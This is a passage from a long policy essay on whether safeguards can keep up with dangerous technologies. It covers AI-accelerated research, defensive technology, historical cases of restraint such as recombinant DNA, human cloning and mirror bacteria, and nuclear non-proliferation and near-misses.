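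They admit that little of this has happened. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to work together and thousands of organisations to improve their defences, and they consider the American federal government bad at all of it. When they wrote, it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. This is a problem for anyone who expects control to catch up, because safeguards that have only been recommended haven't narrowed the gap.

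In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the continuity with the past. He doesn't expect this soon. Commenting later on Anthropic's chart of how much of its own research AI was doing, he pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need people. He expects research to go the same way, with people doing the parts that are hard to specify. But he thinks human control could fail if AI systems built their successors in a closed loop, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. So although he is a leading opponent of preventive restrictions, he is willing to regulate at least one activity before it has harmed anyone.

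### Protective technology

Another reason to expect the gap to close is that research also produces defences. In 2002, Bostrom proposed that defences should arrive before the dangers they protect against, which involves delaying dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. He called this differential technological development.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in twenty years and a defence against it in twenty-five, leaving the world exposed for five years. If extra funding brought the defence forward by six years, it would arrive first, even if nobody delayed the dangerous technology. But somebody has to know in advance which technology is dangerous and which is defensive, and as the missile shield showed, that can be hard to agree on.

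Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", with "d" standing mainly for defensive and "acc" for acceleration. He wanted inventors to favour technologies that help people protect themselves, such as better air filters against disease and software whose security a computer can prove. He also wanted defences that work without a central authority, since an authority strong enough to protect everyone might become a tyranny. His proposal therefore answers Bostrom's case for surveillance, because police have less reason to watch everyone who might release a germ if a building's air system removes most germs.

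Buterin had looked to defence as an alternative to slowing technology down, but in January 2025 he conceded that it might not be ready in time if superintelligence were only a few years away. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm that AI does. If that wasn't enough, he thought governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give defence more time to develop.

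Computer security, which Kurzweil used as his test case, is still the best evidence for the optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that when the internet was young, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, repairing their software more promptly and testing it automatically. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, some of the testing programs have found flaws on a scale that no human can match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

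A simple calculation shows why attackers may do well at first and badly later. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have a chance p of finding any particular flaw. On average, the attackers will have

100 × p × (1 − p)

flaws that the defenders missed. With poor tools that find 10 per cent of the flaws, that is 9. Better tools that find half of them raise it to 25, and excellent tools that find 99 per cent reduce it to about one. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019, arguing that growing investment by both sides can favour attack to begin with and defence in the end.

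The calculation assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. It also counts flaws, although attackers may need only one. Even if both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the attackers know of at least one that the defenders missed. That risk may be tolerable for an online shop, which can restore its data from a backup, but not for a system that launches missiles.

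Defence against germs is harder still. An essay in Persuasion argues that the same AI that could design a deadly virus could also develop vaccines, perhaps even one that works against every such threat. This may be right about design, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, and by then more than a million people had died.

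This shows that two of the reasons for optimism conflict. The slowness of hospitals, power companies and government offices is supposed to protect society from sudden change, but defences have to spread through the same institutions. Defenders usually have to wait for that process while attackers can skip it, so the slower diffusion is, the longer a good defence may sit unused after the attack it was meant to stop becomes possible.

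### Doubts that technology is accelerating

The gap would be less likely to grow if progress weren't speeding up, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that it isn't. *Singular Simplicity* (2008), his attack on the idea of the singularity, compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, the atomic bomb and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, apart from computing and birth control.

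He also objected to extending trends indefinitely and from one field to another. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that communicating this way would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took enormous concentration, and that further progress would require a much better understanding of the brain. The forecast proved too early, but not absurdly so. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

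Economists have found a more systematic reason for doubt, which is that ideas are getting harder to find. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. They also made the thirteen-year estimate that Fisher and Severini cite, which means that research effort has to double every thirteen years just to keep incomes growing at the same rate.

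If research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, then finding ideas faster makes it get harder sooner. Sustaining ten times the present pace of progress would require research effort to double about every 1.3 years instead of every thirteen. No country could train human scientists at that rate for long. An AI company might keep up with it for a while by running more copies of its models.

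Progress in AI during 2026 has weakened some of these doubts but not others. Nordmann's claim that progress is not accelerating no longer holds for AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by Dean Ball of OpenAI, reports a study of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

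The finding that ideas get harder to find has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that it probably applies to AI research too, since each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. The inference that progress must therefore slow down has weakened, because AI companies have so far increased their spending, and the help they get from AI, by more than enough to compensate.

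Neither finding settles whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than one and grows without limit otherwise. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement. METR's finding suggests that the feedback may be stronger than that, but research that has doubled its speed could also stay at the new speed without accelerating further.

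The doubt about how quickly AI spreads has held up best through 2026, at least for the economy as a whole. It has weakened for programming, where AI spread through whole teams within about a year, and it never applied to attackers.

Stopping the acceleration of technology would not close a gap that already exists. Nordmann's list of the inventions that transformed his grandmother's life includes the atomic bomb, and seventy or eighty years of slower progress would not have made the bomb less destructive.

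## The argument that restraint is possible, and the technologies it rests on

People who doubt that safeguards will arrive in time may prefer that nobody build the most dangerous technologies. That is impossible if competition makes every useful technology unavoidable. But some researchers reply that societies often leave technologies unbuilt, and they have collected cases of widely varying quality as evidence.

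### Restraint as an ordinary choice

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could. She was answering people who feared AI but thought that trying to slow it down would be futile and extreme. Most possible machines are useless, so nobody makes them, and she argued that a machine likely to destroy its makers is at least as useless. People need no treaty to stop them from eating sand, and in her view they would need none to stop them from building such a machine if they understood this.

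She also listed valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that restraint can do harm, but also that people may not pursue a technology even when its benefits are large. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

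Grace complains that people treat a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, a complaint that also fits von Neumann.

AI Impacts, the research group she helped to found, has looked for harder cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Geoengineering has the largest estimated benefit, between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and might cost only a thousandth as much.

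It isn't clear that anyone could have collected that money. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes this as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation, since a technology worth trillions to the world may not give anyone in particular a strong reason to pursue it.

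Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled a longer list of what he calls "paths untaken". His candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet plan for an early form of the internet. He separates restraint that one party chooses alone from restraint that several parties coordinate or outsiders impose. He claims only that the historical record of restraint is better than people at the time tended to expect, not that restraint on AI would be easy or even wise.

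A true case of restraint requires that the technology was feasible, that somebody wanted it, and that the people who could have built or used it deliberately decided not to. The last condition is often the hardest to establish, because a government that cancels a project for its cost may say it did so on principle, and one that cancels on principle may cite the cost.

### The recombinant DNA pause

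By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that everyone followed it.

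The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, but continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them a few years later, when most of the risks seemed smaller than people had feared.

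Thierry (2026), an ecologist who lists technologies that societies have stopped or confined to a niche, stresses that the people closest to this one chose to slow it down. They did so even though it was feasible and exciting. But they paused only some experiments, for about seven months, and always meant to continue. The pause was also easy to keep because a scientist who broke it could hardly publish the result. It is good evidence that a small profession can stop to put safeguards in place, but not an example of giving a technology up.

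### Cloned people, blinding lasers and supersonic airliners

Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that biologists could copy an adult mammal. Thierry notes that dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and that thirty years later there is still no credible case of a cloned human. Enforcement is patchy. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal law against human cloning, so in some places much of the deterrent is the fear of disgrace.

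Part of those thirty years without human cloning shouldn't count as evidence of restraint, because the technique barely worked. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists first cloned a monkey by the same method in 2017. Demand is harder to judge. Some people will pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog, and a few would presumably pay more to clone a dead child, but most infertile couples have better options. Cloning people would also give a country no advantage over its rivals, since the clone of a great general would take decades to grow up and might not want a military career.

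Blinding lasers already worked when governments banned them. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could blind soldiers two or three kilometres away, and the American army was developing lasers of its own. That October, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army has openly adopted such a weapon since.

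The protocol has no inspectors, and probably holds because armies lose little by obeying it. They may still use lasers to aim weapons, to dazzle people temporarily or to disable the sensors on a tank, and they have many other ways to put a soldier out of action. So rivals can agree not to use a working weapon, as Thierry says, but nobody expected this one to decide a war.

More money was at stake in supersonic passenger flight. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a boom that people can hear for miles on either side of its path. When American officials tested booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of the residents they surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. The agency had little trouble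 enforcing the ban because nobody can hide a sonic boom. The ban held for 53 years, and the government is now easing it for aircraft that pass a noise test.

Britain and France built the supersonic Concorde anyway and flew it across the Atlantic until 2003. It burned so much fuel that only their own national airlines bought it, so supersonic travel would probably have stayed rare even without a ban. The ban was also unusually easy politically, because Congress had already cancelled the American aircraft, and by 1973 the ban could keep out only foreign airliners.

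But weak demand can be a result of restraint. AI Impacts points out about nuclear power that engineers usually learn to make things more cheaply by building a lot of them, so opposition that stops construction also keeps the price from falling. If an airline could have flown Concorde from New York to Los Angeles, it might have ordered enough aircraft to pay for a better model.

### Mirror bacteria

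The decision about mirror bacteria concerns an organism that doesn't exist yet. Most of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural DNA twists to the right, and proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules, so they might be nearly useless against it.

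In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a broad discussion of the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be neither allowed nor funded unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The recommendation, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), applies even to bacteria with built-in safeguards, but leaves scientists free to study mirror molecules that might be useful in medicine. According to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*, the group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It considered the foreseeable benefits limited.

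Some of these scientists were giving up their own plans. Adamala and Glass recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who rarely call for bans.

Official bodies have since taken up the recommendation, though no binding global ban exists. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommends that governments agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium, and that scientists met in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss how to govern the field.

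The United States has gone furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to report that their work has moved into a prohibited area can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and stopping private work altogether would require a new law.

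Strictly speaking, this is not yet a case of restraint, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium. The 38 scientists thought that was at least a decade away, but the field has since advanced. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living chemicals to assemble a cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it was neither a mirror cell nor fully alive. Acting this early is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since few people have yet built careers or companies around the technology, but it also means that nobody has yet had to resist much temptation to pursue it.

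There is also less agreement about the steps that could lead to a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror molecules, told Chemistry World that he supported caution but doubted that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, urged scientists to bridge their differences. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes a passage in which he asked them to distinguish present work on molecules from "hypothetical scenarios in the distant future".

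Much of the dispute is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make it far easier to produce mirror proteins for medicine. But at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, some speakers suggested that it might be a red line because it could lead to self-replication. Others thought natural barriers might still prevent that. Von Neumann doubted bans in general because of this dual-use problem, in which the same technology can be both useful and dangerous.

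The agreement would also have to be much more reliable than the one on cloning. A single breach of the cloning ban would produce one child, and the ban could continue, but a single mirror bacterium might be impossible to contain. If fifty laboratories could carry out a forbidden experiment, and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any year, the chance that none did so in eight years would be about 67 per cent, so a clean record that long would be no surprise. The chance that none did so in a century would be less than 1 per cent.

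For that reason, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to come before the first organism exists. They expect that some people might still try to make one, either because they reject the warnings or imagine they could control the result, perhaps as a weapon. They want the United States to engage China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others are trying. In the two-rival example, that promise makes sense only if a country that makes the organism alone does worse than one that abstains. This seems true of mirror bacteria, provided the leaders believe the biologists.

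The Mint opinion piece *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research to five conditions. The scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had arrived, the field was small, no state had tied its standing to being first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. The list is plausible, but a single case can't show that all five were necessary. The pause held even though biologists disagreed at the time about how dangerous recombinant DNA was.

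Researchers in a small field can also change their minds quickly. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

### A secret programme, three children and the guns of Japan

Joy found an encouraging precedent in the United States' renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

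In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but had no proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992. The ban on biological weapons had restrained only the United States, though it had seemed to restrain both superpowers.

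The treaty gave the Soviet government little reason to fear discovery. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that the treaty still has no independent inspection body. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat before he left for America, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. That belief helped to keep the Soviet program going, even though the United States had ended its own.

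Restraint over gene editing failed because of a single scientist. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to edit to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but according to the court that tried him, he and his colleagues had forged the ethical approval. He went to prison for three years.

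Grace mentions this case in passing, as an exception to a rule that countries mostly follow without any agreement. That is fair, since other scientists condemned the experiment and nobody rushed to repeat it. But disapproval is best at deterring people who expect it, and He Jiankui seems to have expected praise. He was punished only after the children were born, and punishing someone after they had created a mirror bacterium would be too late. The temptation to edit embryos is also growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could do it safely.

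Japan's rejection of guns is a famous but poor example of restraint. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades its armies were using thousands of them. The Tokugawa rulers, who took power in the early seventeenth century, confined gun-making mainly to a few licensed centres, and production declined. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin told this as the story of a warrior class that preferred the sword and prevailed for more than two centuries.

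Historians have disputed nearly every part of that story. The Tokugawa government regulated guns but never abolished them. Lords kept them in their arsenals, and farmers used them against wild boar, so villagers in some regions owned more guns than the samurai did. Japan also fought no major war between 1638 and the middle of the nineteenth century, so its armies had little reason to buy many guns. Dafoe's main example of competition, in which American steamships forced Japan to rearm, is still partly right. The foreign threat did drive Japan to modernise its weapons, but it ended a long peace rather than a principled refusal to use guns.

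### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases by how tempting each technology was and how easily others could catch someone using it. Most of the entries are rough judgements, especially the numbers of capable actors.

| Case | Military value | Profit | Ease of detecting a breach | Capable actors | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Unclear at the time | Large, but years away | Moderate, through publication | A small but growing number of laboratories | About 7 months, then rules |
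| Human cloning | None | Small | Moderate, after a birth | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | About 30 years so far, not all of them feasible |
| Blinding lasers | Modest | Small | Easy after use, hard before | Several major powers | 31 years so far |
| Supersonic flight over American land | None for airliners | Doubtful | Very easy | A few aircraft makers | 53 years, now easing |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably none, if leaders understand the risk | Small | Hard | None yet | 2 years so far |
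| Soviet biological weapons | Large, in Soviet eyes | None | Hard without inspectors | Many states | None |
| Gene-edited babies | None | Possibly large | Hard before a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | 3 years, then a known breach |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Large in war, small in peace | Small in peacetime | Moderate | One government and its lords | Over 200 years of regulation, no ban |

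No state in the table gave up a weapon that it thought might decide a war and that its rivals could have built in secret. The two-rival example helps to explain why. Inspectors had to catch more than one cheat in three with the original payoffs, but only about one in eleven if undetected cheating is worth 3.2 instead of 4. States would probably gain little by secretly building blinding lasers, which would explain why the treaty banning them has lasted without inspectors. Soviet leaders thought germ weapons were worth far more, and nobody could inspect their laboratories.

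Restraint can therefore hold even when violations are unlikely to be detected, if the temptation is weak enough. It can also hold when many laboratories are capable of the work, as cloning shows. But He Jiankui's experiment shows that when many people have the ability, a single person who misjudges what others will think can break that restraint.

### Missing cases and false ones

Successful restraint is easy to overlook. A weapon that a committee rejected may be recorded only in an archived memo, so it is less well remembered than weapons that armies used. After a government abandons a project, people also tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas therefore suspects that restraint is more common than it looks.

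The other problem is that a search for restraint turns up technologies that people didn't want or couldn't make. Electric cars were about as popular as petrol cars in America around 1900 and then nearly vanished. Some writers blame a fashion for manly, noisy engines, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and soon ran down. Secret violations can also make restraint look more common than it is. A historian writing in 1985 could reasonably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success for both superpowers, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. Some of today's apparent successes may also involve violations that nobody has discovered.

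Nobody knows how common restraint is, because there is no list of all the tempting technologies that people could have built. Five cases of restraint would be an impressive record out of ten such technologies, but little better than none out of a thousand.

The cases do show that people can hold back some tempting technologies for decades without a world government. This refutes the claim that whatever is feasible soon gets built, but not Dafoe's more careful theory, which is about technologies that give their owners an advantage over rivals. The best test of that theory is whether states have held back from nuclear weapons.

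Two other comparisons would help. Chemical weapons resemble biological ones in many ways, but the 1993 treaty against them has inspectors, unlike the treaty against biological weapons. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. The second comparison is with radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive dust. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them even though an attempt at a treaty failed. This would be strong evidence for restraint if their archives show that generals wanted the weapons and thought they would work, but no evidence if the generals thought them useless.

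Researchers could also fill in part of the missing list by starting from old predictions instead of known outcomes. They could take everything that experts in 1955 thought both feasible and valuable, including the nuclear-powered cars that appealed to David Sarnoff, and find out why each one did or didn't appear. That would at least count both the technologies people built and those they declined. The record on mirror bacteria will also become more informative if a mirror ribosome makes valuable drugs possible, because biologists and their investors will then have something to give up.

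## Nuclear weapons as evidence for both sides

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of restraint and the case both sides cite most. Optimists point out that only nine states have the bomb and that nobody has used one in war since 1945. Pessimists answer that no common authority has ever governed these weapons and that the world has sometimes escaped disaster by luck. Each side has good evidence because people have controlled the bomb much better in some ways than in others.

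### Deciding whether to build

Physicists tried several times to influence whether governments built and used the bomb, mostly without success. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, so that Germany couldn't learn from it. A French team published anyway. American and British physicists did stop publishing in 1940, but a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed the absence of papers, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge him to build a bomb.

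The refugees who had pressed for an American bomb mostly feared a German one. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious project, yet Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project, the American programme, for reasons of conscience. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on people. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and that the American lead would last only a few years. Five days later four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard and 69 colleagues then signed a petition to President Truman, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

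An opinion piece in Common Dreams draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence. They had it before the bomb existed, since nobody else could have built one, but afterwards politicians and generals made the decisions. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers on atomic energy unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

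The most ambitious plan for controlling nuclear weapons was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the American government published in March 1946. Oppenheimer largely wrote it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Nations would keep only the safer activities. The reasoning was that inspectors could never be sure what a national uranium plant was for, but if only the authority could lawfully run one, finding any other plant would prove that somebody was cheating.

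In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet government wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs, which only the United States had, before settling the details of inspection. Neither side gave way, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

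Historians disagree about whether the Baruch Plan could have succeeded. Some blame its failure on Baruch's demand about the veto, or on the two bombs the American navy exploded at Bikini Atoll during the talks. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's technological advantage. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) casts doubt on whether better drafting would have helped, because Stalin had ordered an all-out atomic bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima, almost ten months before Baruch spoke.

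Bernstein's explanation seems the most useful here because it doesn't assume that either side acted in bad faith. Whichever country moved first would have been exposed until the other followed. This supports von Neumann's later argument that an authority able to enforce a ban could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. But the plan started with the hardest task, and governments had more success when their aims were more modest.

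### Limiting who has the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). He also gave a figure of 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Realtime1960s, a site that retells the news of that decade day by day, and later in the same answer he mentioned 25 as a possibility. Nine countries have them now. The table shows estimates of their warheads from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is kept up to date. The estimates include retired warheads that are still intact.

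| State | First test | Warheads at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Russia (then the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| Israel | None confirmed, but armed since about 1967 | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |

Five states tested a bomb in the first twenty years of the nuclear age. Only three more have done so in the 62 years since.

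Kennedy's forecast was conditional, since he was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen without one. But other forecasters made the same mistake. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts and found most of them far too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. Early forecasters asked which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. Their lists included every state that eventually built one, but they predicted the dates poorly. In August 1949 an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one five days later.

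They also exaggerated the race between the superpowers. Yusuf reports a 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four. He thinks that such figures encouraged arms control but also gave American officials a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required. In *Oracles of proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers shared a view of history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", that narrowed the policies they were willing to consider. However, *Long range subjective probability* (2016) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists.

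CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and harsh penalties for states caught trying to build a bomb. The main treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and members with them agree to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

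Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, carry out checks, called safeguards, to make sure that members are not diverting nuclear material. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use cameras and seals to watch the material between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, so measurements alone can't catch someone who diverts plutonium carefully.

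Safeguards have also failed because inspectors looked only where governments invited them. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and three years later it tested a bomb.

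Some states have given up weapons they already had. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as apartheid was ending. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had sent them all to Russia by 1996 in return for money and assurances about its borders. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up theirs too. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Libya ended programmes before they had a bomb.

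This is stronger evidence of restraint than the ban on blinding lasers, because these states gave up a weapon that could decide a war. It also shows that states can resist competitive pressure. But it doesn't refute Dafoe's theory that competition pushes states to adopt military technology, because many of the states that abstained had an American promise of protection, which gave them much of the security a bomb would have. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons when they faced dangerous enemies and had no guarantee they trusted as much.

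So this restraint depends partly on politics that can change. Russia invaded Ukraine anyway, and polls have found that about seven in ten South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb. In *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, published in The Jordan Times, the political scientist Joseph Nye called the future of American alliances the key question.

### Three near-misses

A country with nuclear weapons also has to keep them from exploding by accident or being fired by mistake. No nuclear explosion has ever happened in either way. Historians can interpret that record differently, as the best-known near-misses show.

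In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Each was about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One plunged into a muddy field. The other came down by parachute and completed most of the steps it would have gone through over a target, because the break-up had pulled out the pins meant to keep it inactive. It did not explode, because a switch that the crew controlled from the aircraft was still set to "safe".

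Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, wrote in a secret memo in 1969 that this one simple switch had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. He thought that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb. People who think the danger is exaggerated reply that the switch was there to prevent this, and that it worked.

The accident also exposed a flaw in the usual way of calculating safety. Suppose a bomb has four safety devices, each of which fails once in a hundred times. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in a hundred million times. But if a crash disables three at once, the chance of an explosion is the chance that the fourth fails, which is one in a hundred.

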